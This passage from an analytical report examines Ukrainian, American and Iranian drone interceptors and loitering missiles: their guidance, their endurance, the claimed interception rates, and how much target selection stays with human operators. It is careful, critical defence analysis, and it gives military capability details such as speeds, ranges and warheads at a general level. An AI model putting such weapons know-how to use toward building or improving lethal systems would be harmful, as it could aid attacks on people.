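The published distances for camera guidance are shorter. *ISB-NMPC* describes outdoor tests in which the interceptor approached an almost stationary target from about 150 metres and a target towed by another drone from about 50 metres. Both targets were 30 centimetres across. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) reports interceptions of unpredictable, agile targets from up to 138 metres. Both sets of tests support the claim that a cheap camera can guide a drone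 into another aircraft, though over a shorter distance than interceptor manufacturers advertise.

The tests by van Hamersveld and colleagues are the most informative for Shahed hunting because they used a fixed-wing interceptor, a real moving target and a neural network that controls the aircraft directly. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and gets a numerical reward for good results. They rewarded it for closing the distance and keeping the target in view, and penalised it for violent manoeuvres and for flying too close to a stall. They counted coming within 3 metres of the target as an interception. The project produced more than 120 versions of the network, and the paper concentrates on the one that worked in real flight.

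In simulation, success depended heavily on the direction of approach. The network, which was trained mainly on tail chases, intercepted 83.3% of targets from behind, 57.6% head-on and 47.2% at an angle of 45 degrees. It intercepted 78% of rapidly accelerating targets, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation.

The real flights took place at an airfield in the Netherlands. The first targets were virtual. The computer inserted a box into the data as if the camera had seen an aircraft. The interceptor passed through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and got within 3 metres of a moving one in four of eight. The team then flew against a real aircraft whose pilot was trying to evade, and counted three successes in six attempts. In another attempt, the interceptor chased a bird or a different aircraft, which the people on the ground had also mistaken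 for the target.

Three out of six is also a generous count, because safety pilots took over each time to avoid a crash and nobody knows how many of the three would have hit the target. Video stills show the interceptor 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres from the target, although it probably came closer in the second and third cases. The interceptor's top speed was about 144 kilometres an hour, too slow to catch a Shahed, and the target flew at roughly 54.

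A tail chase gives an interceptor the most time to steer, but in the tests the detector struggled from behind, where the target had a very thin profile and the background was not always clear. A thermal camera should do better there, since a Shahed's engine is at the back. The news site DroneXL reports that Russia has added rear-facing infrared spotlights to its Shaheds to blind thermal cameras.

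### What the pilot of an AI-assisted interceptor still does

SkyFall trained the AI for its P1-Sun Long on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions, according to Varenikova. The company also flies replicas, but could not launch enough to train the system fully. Brave1 says dozens of companies are using the same videos. This saves each company a lot of work, but may also give their systems the same blind spots.

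At the forest demonstration, the pilot flew the interceptor up by hand. The software found the replica Shahed long before the pilot could have, and marked it with a green square on the pilot's screen. The pilot kept flying until the silhouette was clear, ordered the system to follow it, and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough to strike, the pilot pressed a button to order the final attack.

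The machine spotted the target, the pilot chose it and approved the attack, and the machine steered the final approach. The demonstration is good evidence that this division of labour works, but weaker evidence of how often it works in combat. If SkyFall's "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes means fewer than 100, and its "thousands" of interceptions means at least 2,000, AI assisted in under 5% of the interceptions.

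The pilot's second command, the order to strike, has to travel over the radio link when the interceptor is already close to the target, where jamming is worst. Dropping that command would make the drone harder to jam, but the pilot would then commit to the attack earlier, with a worse view of the target. SkyFall and Ukrainian commanders insist on human confirmation before a lethal strike, and Varenikova describes this as an ethical limit more than a technological one.

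F-Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, lets the operator make the decision to intercept earlier. The army already uses its F7 LITAVR to shoot down Russian drones. Delo.ua reports that when a target comes into view up to 2 kilometres away, the operator presses a button labelled "Intercept" and the drone flies to it unaided. In a tail chase at the speeds in the table, the drone would take about a minute to close a 2-kilometre gap, and the operator could call it off during that time only if the radio link held.

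The TFL Anti-Shahed module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, uses machine vision to help the operator notice a target sooner, but the operator still steers the interceptor. The company plans to add full terminal guidance later.

Companies quote widely different distances. SkyFall claims that its system can lock on to a Shahed at up to 500 metres, and that a narrow-angle lens extends detection to 800. F-Drones' 2 kilometres is four times SkyFall's lock-on distance. That is possible, but a camera that sees farther may have a narrower view and miss the target. To make a target look as large at 2 kilometres as it does at 500 metres, a designer could narrow the camera's field of view from 60 degrees to about 16 without adding pixels. If the radar position is then wrong by 500 metres to one side, the target will be 14 degrees off centre and out of the picture. A higher-resolution camera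 would avoid this trade-off, but most thermal cameras on interceptors have low resolution.

Other companies divide the work similarly. The German firm Tytan Technologies says its interceptor handles detection and navigation on board, while people make the critical decisions (Rozouvan, *Tytan Interceptor UAV being used in combat by Ukraine, says manufacturer*). The Octopus, which Ukraine developed with British help, also uses image recognition for its final approach.

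A manufacturer can change the type of target a drone pursues by changing its software. In the same forest tests, SkyFall used AI to guide drones towards ground targets. One system adjusted its aim to follow a van, and another locked on to a SkyFall employee posing as a Russian soldier, then waited for the pilot's order.

### Merops

Merops is an American system with fixed-wing interceptors. US and Ukrainian officials describe it as the first of its kind on the battlefield. It began when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, visited the front in the summer of 2023. He wanted to build a battle drone, but Ukrainian drone operators steered him towards defence against drones (Schwirtz, 2026, *To Fight Iran’s Drones, U.S. Taps Ukraine’s Hard-Earned Knowledge*). His company, originally called Project Eagle, is now Perennial Autonomy.

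The system has a command station, launchers and interceptors named Surveyor. A Surveyor is about a metre long, flies at up to 280 kilometres an hour and costs about $15,000. Military Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026) gives its range as 5 to 20 kilometres and its warhead as 2 kilograms. It can ram its target or explode nearby, so a near miss may be enough. Because it costs several times as much as a Sting, crews do not use it on every target. A representative of Dignitas, the Ukrainian charity that trains crews, said shooting down a Molniya, which costs up to $1,600, would not be worth the money.

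#### Who flies it

Accounts of how the interceptors are controlled seem to conflict. Schwirtz describes a pilot flying the interceptor remotely from the ground. Altman (2026), in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*, quotes a description saying the interceptors can be either autonomous or remotely piloted. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech* (2026) says the interceptors locate and destroy drones autonomously "once they are within visual or sensor range".

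The last phrase probably reconciles them. A pilot can fly a Surveyor towards the target, and when it gets close it can use its own sensors to home in on radio signals, radar or heat. The crews in LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026) fit this reading. Each has three or four people: a pilot, a navigator, a technician for the explosives and, in some units, an engineer for the catapult or antennas. One soldier said Merops makes the job "50% easier" because the drone locks on from a good distance. With his previous interceptor, he had to look for the target on the screen from about 200 metres away.

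#### From Ukraine to Poland and the Gulf

Military Times and FPRI date the first use of Merops in Ukraine to mid-2024, but a Dignitas project leader told LB.ua that it began operating there in May 2025. He may have meant wider use or his own organisation's involvement.

After about two dozen Russian drones crossed into Poland in September 2025, Merops was sent to Poland and Romania. In November, US and Polish soldiers launched Surveyors at the Nowa Dęba training ground in Poland. Romania added the system to its national air defences in June 2026, and Lithuania has bought 48 interceptors. At least six NATO countries have bought Merops or are buying it, according to Minval Politika's *Система Merops, испытанная ВСУ, заинтересовала шесть стран НАТО*, which cites Business Insider.

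After war with Iran broke out in late February 2026, the US Army placed the largest order, buying 13,000 interceptors in about eight days, and sent thousands to the Middle East. Fortune (2026) reported that some would go to places without US forces, mostly straight from the manufacturer. By October, Merops had become a formal US Army programme after a 142-day process (Newdick, 2026, *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*).

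There is much less evidence of what Merops did in the Gulf. In April the Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Congress that the interceptors had protected US troops, but did not say how often the Army had used them or how many Shaheds they had shot down. A later report, covered in Babel's *Медіа: США вперше збили іранський «Шахед» системою Merops*, describes the downing of a Shahed over Kuwait as the first time US forces had used Merops in combat. Perhaps another country's crews had operated the interceptors earlier, or Driscoll was counting their deployment as protection. Either way, the order for 13,000 interceptors is not evidence that they worked in the Gulf.

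#### What the 95% counts

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* cites reported interception rates "as high as 95 percent". That figure is the top of a range, not an average, and it is given without a denominator. It could be a percentage of interceptors launched, of targets engaged, or of attempts in which the drone had already locked on. The last would exclude every flight in which the crew never found the Shahed.

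LB.ua reports a similar result and gives the number of interceptors used. The best shift by a Merops crew in 2026 destroyed 32 targets with 34 interceptors, or 94%. The most targets destroyed in one shift with any type of interceptor is 47, using 54 drones, or 87%. By contrast, Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council puts the overall success rate of interceptor drones at just over 60%.

If each launch had an independent 60% chance of success, a crew would get 32 or more out of 34 about once in 130,000 shifts of that size. So Merops is probably better than the average interceptor, at least on a good night with a good crew. But a record shift is a poor guide to what a buyer should expect in an ordinary week.

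Two other Merops percentages are shares of kills, not hit rates. Officials told Schwirtz that Merops accounted for around 90% of the Shaheds destroyed before similar systems came into use. In November 2025, Brigadier General Curtis King, a US air defence commander, said it accounted for 40% of all Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine, according to Military Times' *Video purportedly shows Ukrainian unit running down Russian Shahed* (2026).

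King's 40% figure cannot be right if he meant Shaheds stopped by any method. Anokhin's estimates imply that Ukraine stopped about 25,000 strike drones in 2025, and 40% of those would be 10,000. But Merops had shot down just over 1,000 Shaheds by November 2025, and in mid-2026 a production partner put its total at a little over 4,000 Russian drones of all kinds. King may have meant 40% of the Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones, which is far more plausible.

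Military Times mentions footage from June 2026 of Merops interceptors failing to stop a Russian drone, and a failed test in Romania that the military blamed on "target maneuvering". Russia had introduced evasive flying on Shaheds in July and August 2025, and Merops' engineers needed two weeks to find a countermeasure, according to Dignitas. Van Hamersveld and colleagues measured the same weakness in simulation, where accelerating targets reduced every controller's success rate. The engineers' quick response is encouraging, but a manoeuvre that defeats the tracker could still let many Shaheds through in two weeks.

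### Coming back for another pass

When a piloted interceptor misses, the pilot has to find the target again and line up a new attack. The Ukrainian company Yartura has automated this on the Dancer 4.5.0, a fixed-wing interceptor with a claimed speed of 450 kilometres an hour and a range of 30 kilometres. If the first pass fails, the drone circles round and attacks again without waiting for the operator, according to Defence Blog's *Ukrainian firm develops AI drone hunter that re-engages until target is hit*. Yartura's co-founder said the drone did this in its first flight tests. Those tests can't support the headline's "until target is hit", because the battery limits how long the drone can keep attacking.

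An interceptor that misses needs time to turn for a second pass. If the Dancer overshoots a Shahed at 450 kilometres an hour and turns at three times the acceleration of gravity (an invented figure), a full circle takes 27 seconds. By then the Shahed is 1.4 kilometres away, well beyond the distance at which SkyFall claims to lock on. Slowing to 250 kilometres an hour before turning cuts the circle to 15 seconds and the gap to under 800 metres. A good re-attack system therefore has to manage the interceptor's speed and predict the target's position while the camera is pointing away from it.

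The prediction also affects who selects the target. The operator chose one particular Shahed, and that decision covers a second attack on it. But Shaheds often fly in groups and look alike. If the drone circles back and locks on to a neighbouring aircraft instead of the one it missed, it has selected a new target that no person approved. Over a field at night this might not matter if the new target is another Shahed, but it would matter a good deal if it were a Ukrainian interceptor.

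An interceptor can also re-attack without being designed to. In the Dutch simulator, each training run ended when the interceptor reached its target, so the network never practised what to do afterwards. The flights against virtual targets continued past that point, and after passing through the target, the interceptor turned hard to get it back in view. Training had rewarded it for keeping the target in view. The behaviour was harmless and would be useful after a real miss, but the designers learned of it by watching the aircraft.

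### Weather and the empty screen

Soldiers confirm that terminal guidance works in combat and helps, especially with new pilots, but they are less convinced that it solves the whole problem. A sergeant in an anti-aircraft drone platoon, call sign "Pegasus", told the Ukrainian press that computer vision spots small targets faster, but that its effectiveness still depends heavily on the weather. He thinks the hardest part is getting the drone to the right area and finding the target before the automatic mode can start.

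A Merops trainee named Luka described the same difficulty to LB.ua. The programs that predict a Shahed's path can be wrong by a kilometre, while the pilot of an ordinary interceptor has to spot it from 200 metres. He called a successful interception "a huge stroke of luck". He said the best data comes straight from a well-calibrated radar with a competent operator. A camera that can recognise a Shahed from farther away makes the search easier, so he expected many more successes with Merops. The detector may help these crews more than the automatic steering does.

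The Dignitas project leader said that no camera can yet cope with bad weather. Denys, an instructor, disagreed. He had operated drones in hail, heavy snow and fog, but they had no automatic target acquisition, so the pilot did everything by hand. One pilot's experience is a good reason to keep manual controls on an automated drone, though it does not prove that people see better than neural networks in fog. In the Dutch simulations, winds of up to 9 metres a second had little effect on the trained network, but wind, unlike fog, does not hide the target.

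Some invented numbers illustrate the possible gain from better steering. The earlier saturation example assumed that 40% of attempts succeed. Suppose the crew gets the target on camera in half of its attempts and hits it in 80% of those. Perfect terminal guidance would raise the success rate from 40% to 50%, and the 20 crews in that example would stop up to 40 drones instead of 32. Getting the target on camera in 65% of attempts, with the same steering, would raise the success rate to 52%.

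Automatic steering also saves the pilot very little time. Of the 15 minutes an attempt lasts in the example, the last 500 metres of a tail chase take 16 seconds, and F-Drones' 2 kilometres take about a minute. That saving is too small to let one pilot look after three interceptors. Jamming and the shortage of skilled pilots therefore explain this kind of automation better than the number of attackers does. Brave1 gives shorter training and fewer human errors as the benefits. To let one person handle several interceptions at once, a company must also automate the launch and the flight out, as MaXon, the firm behind the Kharkiv system, set out to do.

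## MaXon's interceptor, which waits in the air for an operator's choice

MaXon Systems is the Kyiv start-up behind the interceptor that Fedorov announced in June 2026. Oleksiy Solntsev founded the company in early 2025, planning to build a rather different weapon. The interceptor takes off when an operator presses one button, climbs to a set altitude and stays there. When the operator picks a target and presses a second button, the drone attacks it.

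### From balloons to a drone that stays up by itself

The first design launched interceptors from tethered balloons. dev.ua's *A Ukrainian defense tech manufacturer has raised $300,000* (2025) lists three parts: an air or ground platform, MaXon's own detection and guidance system, and the interceptors. The balloons came from a Ukrainian company, Aerobavovna, whose smallest model can reach 500 metres seven minutes after leaving its vehicle, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Balloons Enable Communication Relay Over 100 km*. In a Ukrainian balloon system of this kind described by UNITED24 Media, a thermal camera on the balloon detects a drone, the balloon releases an interceptor, and an operator guides it to the target.

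By August 2025 the system was in combat tests in the Kyiv and Chernihiv regions. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Company Tests Air-Launched Drone Interceptors* describes the carrier as a "drone-mother", not a balloon. According to the article, the carrier makes up for the short range of quadcopter interceptors by staying on station, so they are already in the air when the target arrives.

Starting from 500 metres saves only about 12 seconds, based on the climb rate of 23 seconds per kilometre listed for one Ukrainian interceptor. The main benefits of a balloon are that it holds the interceptor up without draining its battery and lifts the camera above trees and buildings.

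Solntsev said that 20 to 25 of these systems could protect all of Kyiv if the company's hypotheses were confirmed. The city covers about 840 square kilometres, so each system would have guarded a circle with a radius of roughly 3.5 kilometres. (Some reports repeat the figure for the 2026 drone, but he gave it for the earlier design.)

MaXon then shelved the balloons to reach the battlefield faster, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026), which relays an interview Solntsev gave to the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media. The company's 2025 trials had also exposed two problems with piloted interceptors. They worked well in good weather with a skilled pilot, but much less well otherwise. And when several Shaheds arrived together from different directions, even a very good crew could deal with only one at a time. These problems are reasons to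 automate the flight but not to give up balloons, since a drone released from a balloon could fly itself just as well.

From the start, MaXon wanted interceptors that waited in the air, so in this case persistence did not follow from automation. The company first used a balloon to keep them there. The new drone has wings and enough energy to stay up without one.

The difficulty of stopping several Shaheds at once supports the claim that the number of attacking drones leads to automation, because neither speed nor jamming explains that difficulty. But the account comes from a man who sells the solution, and ten skilled crews might manage a raid that is too much for one. Ukraine has trouble finding enough crews. SkyFall's head of autonomy told Varenikova that his company can make 50,000 interceptors a month, and that training enough pilots is the bigger challenge. The pilots Ukraine has are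 on duty around the clock.

Officials have also overstated the growth in attacks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* cites Fedorov as saying that Shahed launches were rising by 35% each month. At that rate, launches would grow more than 36-fold in a year. The monthly counts rose by about a quarter between April and May 2026, then fell.

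### One engagement, two buttons

In February 2026 MaXon still described three human actions: launching the interceptor, selecting the target and confirming the engagement. Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* calls the interceptor the Eichel and reports that its automatic final approach was still being tested. The June accounts describe only two button presses. MaXon may have dropped the confirmation, or the second press may be the confirmation.

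The first button launches the drone to a pre-set altitude. Once it is flying steadily, it waits for a target. It navigates using beacons and its own sensors, so jamming satellite navigation should not throw it off course.

Meanwhile, the operator watches a screen that shows aircraft tracked by radar, selects one and presses Start. The operator can also choose the drone's approach speed and direction, but does not steer it. Near the target, software from a Dutch company that MaXon has not named searches for the Shahed, locks on and guides the drone in. The warhead weighs one kilogram.

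MaXon's operator decides earlier than the pilot in SkyFall's forest demonstration, who kept flying until the target's silhouette was clear before ordering the attack. The operator chooses which radar track to attack before the interceptor has detected anything, and the software then assesses whether the object it finds there is a Shahed.

In Forsal.pl's *Ukraińcy znaleźli sposób na roje Shahedów. Ta broń zmieni oblicze wojny*, another report of the interview, Solntsev says automatic flight makes interception much more likely in bad weather, because it no longer depends on what the operator can see. That is plausible for the flight out, but the drone still has to find the Shahed at the end. Tech.eu lists all-weather terminal guidance, with a radar on the interceptor, among MaXon's future plans, so the June version probably still has trouble with fog and low cloud.

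### Endurance, speed and price

The drone can cruise for up to 70 minutes, so keeping one in the air through an eight-hour night would take seven flights. SkyFall's new JetKiller can stay up for 15 minutes, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian defense firm Skyfall unveils new 'JetKiller' interceptor drone* (2026), so covering the same night would take 32 flights. The Lviv company Besomar claims its interceptor can wait for up to two hours, the German broadcaster DW reports.

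Warning of a raid often comes well before the first Shahed is within reach. Because the interceptors can wait in the air, a crew can use that time to launch several, then assign targets as the Shaheds arrive. If a drone that never gets a target can land and fly again, its flight costs little more than charging. Otherwise, seven such flights cost about $24,500 at the quoted price of about $3,500 per drone.

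MaXon gives its interceptor's working radius as 30 kilometres, which is useful only if radar can detect targets far enough away. At 225 kilometres an hour, the drone takes eight minutes to fly 30 kilometres, and in that time a Shahed covers about 25. The operator therefore needs to be tracking an incoming Shahed when it is about 55 kilometres away for the drone to meet it at the edge of the radius. Tech.eu puts the proven range of MaXon's own detection unit at 16 kilometres. With only that unit, the drone would meet a Shahed flying straight at the launch site about 9 kilometres out. Interceptions farther away require the national radar network, which UNITED24 Media says the system connects to.

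Its usual pursuit speed is 200 to 250 kilometres an hour, and it can reach 300 for several minutes. The difference matters a great deal if it has to chase a Shahed from behind:

| Interceptor speed | Margin over a Shahed at 185 km/h | Time to close 1 km | Distance the Shahed flies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km/h | 15 km/h | 4 minutes | 12.3 km |
| 250 km/h | 65 km/h | 55 seconds | 2.8 km |
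| 300 km/h | 115 km/h | 31 seconds | 1.6 km |

At the low end of its pursuit speed, the drone can barely catch a Shahed. An operator can avoid most of the chase by keeping an interceptor waiting ahead of the target.

Solntsev also says that the drone has enough energy to pursue one target, break off and pursue another in the same flight. A failed or cancelled chase therefore need not waste the interceptor, though with one warhead it can destroy only one target. An operator could also redirect it if a more dangerous drone appeared.

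The main reason to use MaXon's drone is that it needs fewer skilled people. Its low price is not much of an advantage over other interceptors. If a $2,100 Sting hits 60% of the time, roughly the average that Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council gives for all interceptor drones, each kill costs $3,500. MaXon's drone would have to hit every time to match that.

### 95% of what?

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* describes the 95% as a share of the full interception cycle, from launching the drone to destroying the Shahed. This excludes radar detection, which happens before launch, but does not specify whether the share is of steps or of time. A count of steps would probably give a lower number. If the steps are launching, climbing, holding, choosing a target, ordering the attack, flying out, recognising the target, tracking it and striking, a person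 does or starts three of the nine. A share of time fits better, because 5% of a ten-minute flight is 30 seconds, perhaps enough to choose a track and press a button.

Two reports of Solntsev's interview give the number other meanings. Defence Blog writes that the Kharkiv test showed "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making minor manual corrections. Forsal.pl writes that operators corrected the route in some cases, but that the whole process ran automatically in 95% of cases. The figure would then be a share of flights. With fewer than ten flights, a single manual correction would bring the share below 90%, and a true 95% would need about 20 flights.

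Solntsev claimed only "several" confirmed kills. There could have been 20 flights and several kills, in which case most of the flights failed, or the 95% could be a rough description of how little the pilots had to do. Neither version is enough to calculate a success rate. The 95% describes automation, which doesn't show how often the drone hits its target, but it is easy to confuse with the reported interception rate for Merops, which DroneXL mentions in the same article.

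The figure also comes from people with an interest in it. Brave1 supported MaXon's development, took part in its funding round and published the combat video. The ministry's statement gives neither a kill count nor a method. razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* adds that the trials documented single targets, which left unconfirmed how the system would behave in the mass attacks it was built for.

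### When the first kill happened

DroneXL credits the first confirmed combat interceptions to Ukraine's 12th Separate Special Purpose Center, a special forces unit. It dates them to 8 June 2026, but it seems to have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the interceptions. Fedorov's post, which RBC-Ukraine reproduces, has the same date, and in it he says the trials were already complete. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* (2026) reports that Brave1 released its video on the day of the announcement.

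UNITED24 Media says Brave1 reported on the system on 22 May. If so, the first successful interception happened at least 17 days before Fedorov's announcement. But UNITED24 Media may have got the date wrong, since its wording closely follows the June statement. Either way, the drone had shot down a Shahed by 8 June. MaXon's interceptors had met real targets by February, when Tech.eu reported several contacts under automatic guidance, although it did not call them kills.

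In June MaXon was preparing to fill its first order from a military unit. It was behind schedule, since in February it had aimed to make its first sales early in the year. It was also going through codification, the registration that Ukraine requires before official military procurement. The ministry said it was scaling up proven systems but gave no production numbers. The combat claims from June therefore describe a system on trial and don't show how it would perform in the larger raids of the autumn.

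### Calling it off after the order

An operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media, and razomua.media specifies that this is possible until impact. On a 30-kilometre flight, the operator has about eight minutes to reconsider, compared with 12 seconds for the crew of a ship with a Phalanx in the earlier example.

Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża dron oparty na AI, który autonomicznie zestrzeliwuje rosyjskie Shahedy* (2026) says instead that the operator takes over at the end and sets off the warhead. Forsal.pl probably misread what Brave1 means by a human in the loop. The ministry says that the system tracks and engages the target autonomously, and Forsal.pl's own report of the interview says that the AI guides the drone until detonation.

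The operator can cancel an attack only while the radio link works, and accounts of the system do not explain what the drone does if it loses the link after the operator has pressed Start. If MaXon programmed it to carry on, the drone would be hard to jam, but the operator could not recall it once the link was lost. If MaXon programmed it to give up, Russian jammers could protect a Shahed by cutting the link. Early jamming would hinder even a drone that carried on, because a Shahed can change course during an eight-minute flight and the interceptor needs fresh radar positions to follow it.

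### Waiting without choosing

| Question | MaXon's interceptor, as described in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Where may it go? | Up to about 30 km from the launch site, where radar can supply a track |
| How long does it stay out? | Up to 70 minutes at cruising speed |
| Who finds the target? | Radar on the ground, then the drone's own sensors close to the target |
| Who selects it? | The operator |
| What does it do after a miss? | It may have the energy for a second target; the published accounts do not describe an automatic second pass |
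| Who can call it off? | The operator, until impact, while the link holds |

The drone is a loitering weapon because it stays in the air without a target, but it does not search for targets. If nobody presses Start, it holds its altitude until its energy runs low. By the earlier definition of agency (pursuing a goal over time by choosing one's own targets and actions), it has less agency than a Phalanx on automatic, which ranks threats and picks which to shoot first.

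The operator selects a dot on a radar screen, and the software has to match that dot to an aircraft. If two Shaheds are flying close together, the interceptor could attack the wrong one. That would be a mistake in carrying out the operator's choice, but it would be harmless because both aircraft are Shaheds.

The drone itself imposes very little of this restraint. A program at the control station could take the list of radar tracks, assign the nearest waiting drone to each and trigger Start. The drone would fly as it does now, but the system as a whole would be selecting its own targets. Any assessment of how autonomous the interceptor is therefore has to include the software on the ground.

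### Automatic launch, and one operator for many drones

MaXon's system cannot launch by itself, but other companies are working on automatic launch. SkyFall told Varenikova that it is testing interceptors that launch as soon as radar detects an attack. In July 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported on a LITAVR interceptor that can take off on its own, calling it the world's first fully autonomous copter of its kind. LB.ua's *WIY Drones представила автономну систему перехоплення повітряних цілей* (2026) reports that WIY Drones, another Ukrainian company, has shown an interceptor that takes off automatically and flies to an assigned sector. Once it arrives, a pilot confirms the target and detonates the warhead by hand. The company has tested automatic detonation internally and is still refining it.

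If a drone climbs and waits after an automatic launch, the launch does not commit anyone to an attack, and a false alarm wastes a flight at worst. If it instead heads straight for whatever set off the radar, the system has already provisionally selected a target, and a person has only a few minutes to confirm or reject it. The shorter a drone's endurance, the more likely designers are to want it to head straight for the target.

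MaXon plans for one operator to run several launch sites from tens or hundreds of kilometres away. Solntsev compares this to a Patriot battery, where one command post controls several launchers. A single command post could also stop two sites from chasing the same Shahed. About 210 sites, each with a radius of 30 kilometres, would cover Ukraine if gaps and overlaps are ignored. Forsal.pl writes that the current design already lets one crew handle several interceptors, but Varenikova reported in June that each pilot was still handling one mission at a time.

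DroneXL asks whether human approval could still work on a night with 2,000 drones, which might arrive faster than operators can authorise attacks. It seems that it could, based on some invented numbers. If choosing a target and pressing Start takes 30 seconds, approving one attack on each drone would take about 17 hours, which two operators could share over a ten-hour night. If half of the drones came in a single hour, it would take nine operators. Pilots limit the number of attacks because flying takes so long, and MaXon has already automated the flying. The size of the raids is therefore a much weaker reason to automate the choice of target than to automate the flying.

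Calling off attacks would be harder. An operator who orders an attack every 30 seconds, with each flight lasting eight minutes, has 16 drones in the air at once and no time to watch any of them. The operator could still cancel an attack, but would be unlikely to notice when to do so. Limiting each operator to four drones in flight would leave more time for checking and still allow 30 attacks an hour, compared with four for a manual crew in the earlier saturation example.

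## Loitering interceptors that search for targets themselves

MaXon's interceptor waits in the air, but it attacks only what an operator picks on a screen. Iran appears to have built a missile that doesn't need an operator to pick its target. The 358, which the Houthi movement in Yemen calls Saqr (falcon), flies to an area, circles there and attacks an aircraft when its heat sensor finds one. If it works as described, people choose only where and when to send it.

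### How the 358 is supposed to work

The 358 missile became publicly known after November 2019, when the crew of the US destroyer *Forrest Sherman* stopped a boat smuggling Iranian weapons to Yemen and found two on board. According to Janes, a UN panel described it as a "cruise missile, possible for surface-to-air use". The panel's uncertainty is understandable because the missile has the wings and engine of a small cruise missile and what looks like the fuze of an anti-aircraft missile.

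It is about 2.7 metres long. A solid-fuel rocket launches it from a rail and then drops away, and a small jet engine takes over. Satellite and inertial navigation guide it to the chosen area, where it flies a figure of eight until it finds a target or runs out of fuel. TWZ's *Bizarre Iranian ‘Loitering SAM’ Shown To Russian Defense Minister* notes that it flies too slowly to be much use against combat jets, so its realistic targets are helicopters and drones.

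The claim that the 358 flies in a figure of eight has less support than the number of articles repeating it suggests. Janes and TWZ both take it from unnamed US military officials who spoke to the New York Times in 2020, and EurAsian Times (2026) quotes the same article. The recovered missiles have an engine and wings suited to long, slow flight, which would make little sense on an ordinary anti-aircraft missile. This suggests that the 358 loiters, but someone would have to read its software to learn the flight pattern from the missiles. Iran International's *IRGC Media Claim Yemeni Anti-Air Missile Is Iranian Technology* reports that Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, also calls the 358 a loitering weapon for use against drones and helicopters. Tasnim's link to the Guards makes it well placed to know, but also gives it a reason to boast about Iranian weapons.

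The missile has a seeker in its nose and a ring of about a dozen infrared lenses around its body, but accounts of what the ring does conflict. Janes thought the photographs showed an optical proximity fuze, which would set off the warhead as the missile passed close to an aircraft. Officials cited by The New York Times believed the ring helped the missile defeat the countermeasures helicopters use against heat-seekers, which would make it part of the guidance. TWZ suggests the ring may detect warm objects and point the nose seeker at them. A ring that detects targets would help the missile search, because it would cover both sides, while the nose seeker covers only what is roughly ahead.

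Militarnyi describes the simplest arrangement, in which the missile locks on automatically when an object hotter than its background enters the seeker's view, without radar or ground control. This is a very crude form of target selection. A seeker that worked only this way would also lock on to a friendly helicopter or an airliner, so their safety would depend entirely on the crew's choice of area.

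It is also doubtful that anyone can call the missile off. At least one known example has a prominent antenna on its back, which TWZ thinks might allow some basic control. Defence Security Asia says that ground controllers can send brief course corrections, but that doesn't necessarily mean they can cancel the attack. Without a working link, the missile keeps searching until it finds a target or runs out of fuel.

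Of the interceptors described so far, the 358 is therefore the closest to an agent as defined earlier, because it pursues a goal over time and picks its own target. It does this with very little intelligence, since it has a place to circle and a rule about heat. Its parts include a small gas turbine and a motion sensor that two Dutch companies sell commercially. An interceptor can search for and select targets without sophisticated AI if its designers accept crude selection.

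### Who has it and what it has hit

Iran has supplied the 358 to the Houthis, to Hezbollah in Lebanon and to militias in Iraq. In October 2021 an Iraqi militia said it had found one near an air base. Binnie argues in *Iraqi militia 'finds' loitering SAM* that the militia was really showing off its own missile. The launcher beside it was a crude rail on a base weighed down with cinder blocks, so a crew needs very little equipment to use a 358. Iran had deployed a successor, the 359, by January 2025, according to Fenix Insight's *Project 359 Loitering Surface-to-Air Missile*.

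The missile's combat record is hard to establish. When Iran showed the 358 to Russia's defence minister in 2023, TWZ wrote that there was no hard evidence of it shooting down anything, although a US official said the Houthis had fired some at American drones. The Houthis then shot down three MQ-9 Reapers, large American surveillance and attack drones, in under six months:

| Reaper lost | What is known about the weapon |
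|---|---|
| November 2023 | Two analysts, Yair Ramati and Yaakov Lappin, credit a 358 |
| February 2024 | The Pentagon's first indications pointed to a surface-to-air missile of unnamed type |
| April 2024 | A trade publication links the loss to the 358; the US military did not comment |

The first attribution comes from MilitaryLeak (2024) and the last from Defence Industry Europe, and neither source gives wreckage or tracking data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Houthis Shoot Down Second Air Force MQ-9 in Three Months* includes the Pentagon's statement. ABC News' *Yemen's Houthi rebels claim they shot down another US MQ-9 drone* reports that the Houthi spokesman gave no details of the method used in another claimed shootdown, over Marib province.

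Not every lost Reaper can be credited to the 358, because the Houthis have other missiles that can reach one. TWZ describes their Barq missiles as probably based on a radar-guided Iranian family. CENTCOM's *Statement from US Central Command on attacks against U.S. observation aircraft* (2019) attributed a Reaper loss in June 2019 to an SA-6, an old Soviet design. The 358 has probably brought down at least one Reaper, since it suits the target and several specialists believe it has done so, but any count would be a guess.

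Defense Daily's *Drones May Play Significant Role in Future Air Superiority* reports that the US Air Force lost 45 Reapers over Iran in the 2026 war, but does not name the weapons responsible. NDTV's *Explained* describes Iranian footage of missiles hitting US fighter jets, apparently filmed with optical and infrared sensors, and says air strikes had probably destroyed most of Iran's radar-guided missile systems. That would make a missile that needs no radar more valuable. But crews of many kinds of missile can use infrared cameras, so the footage does not show that a 358 was used.

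### Ambush without a radar

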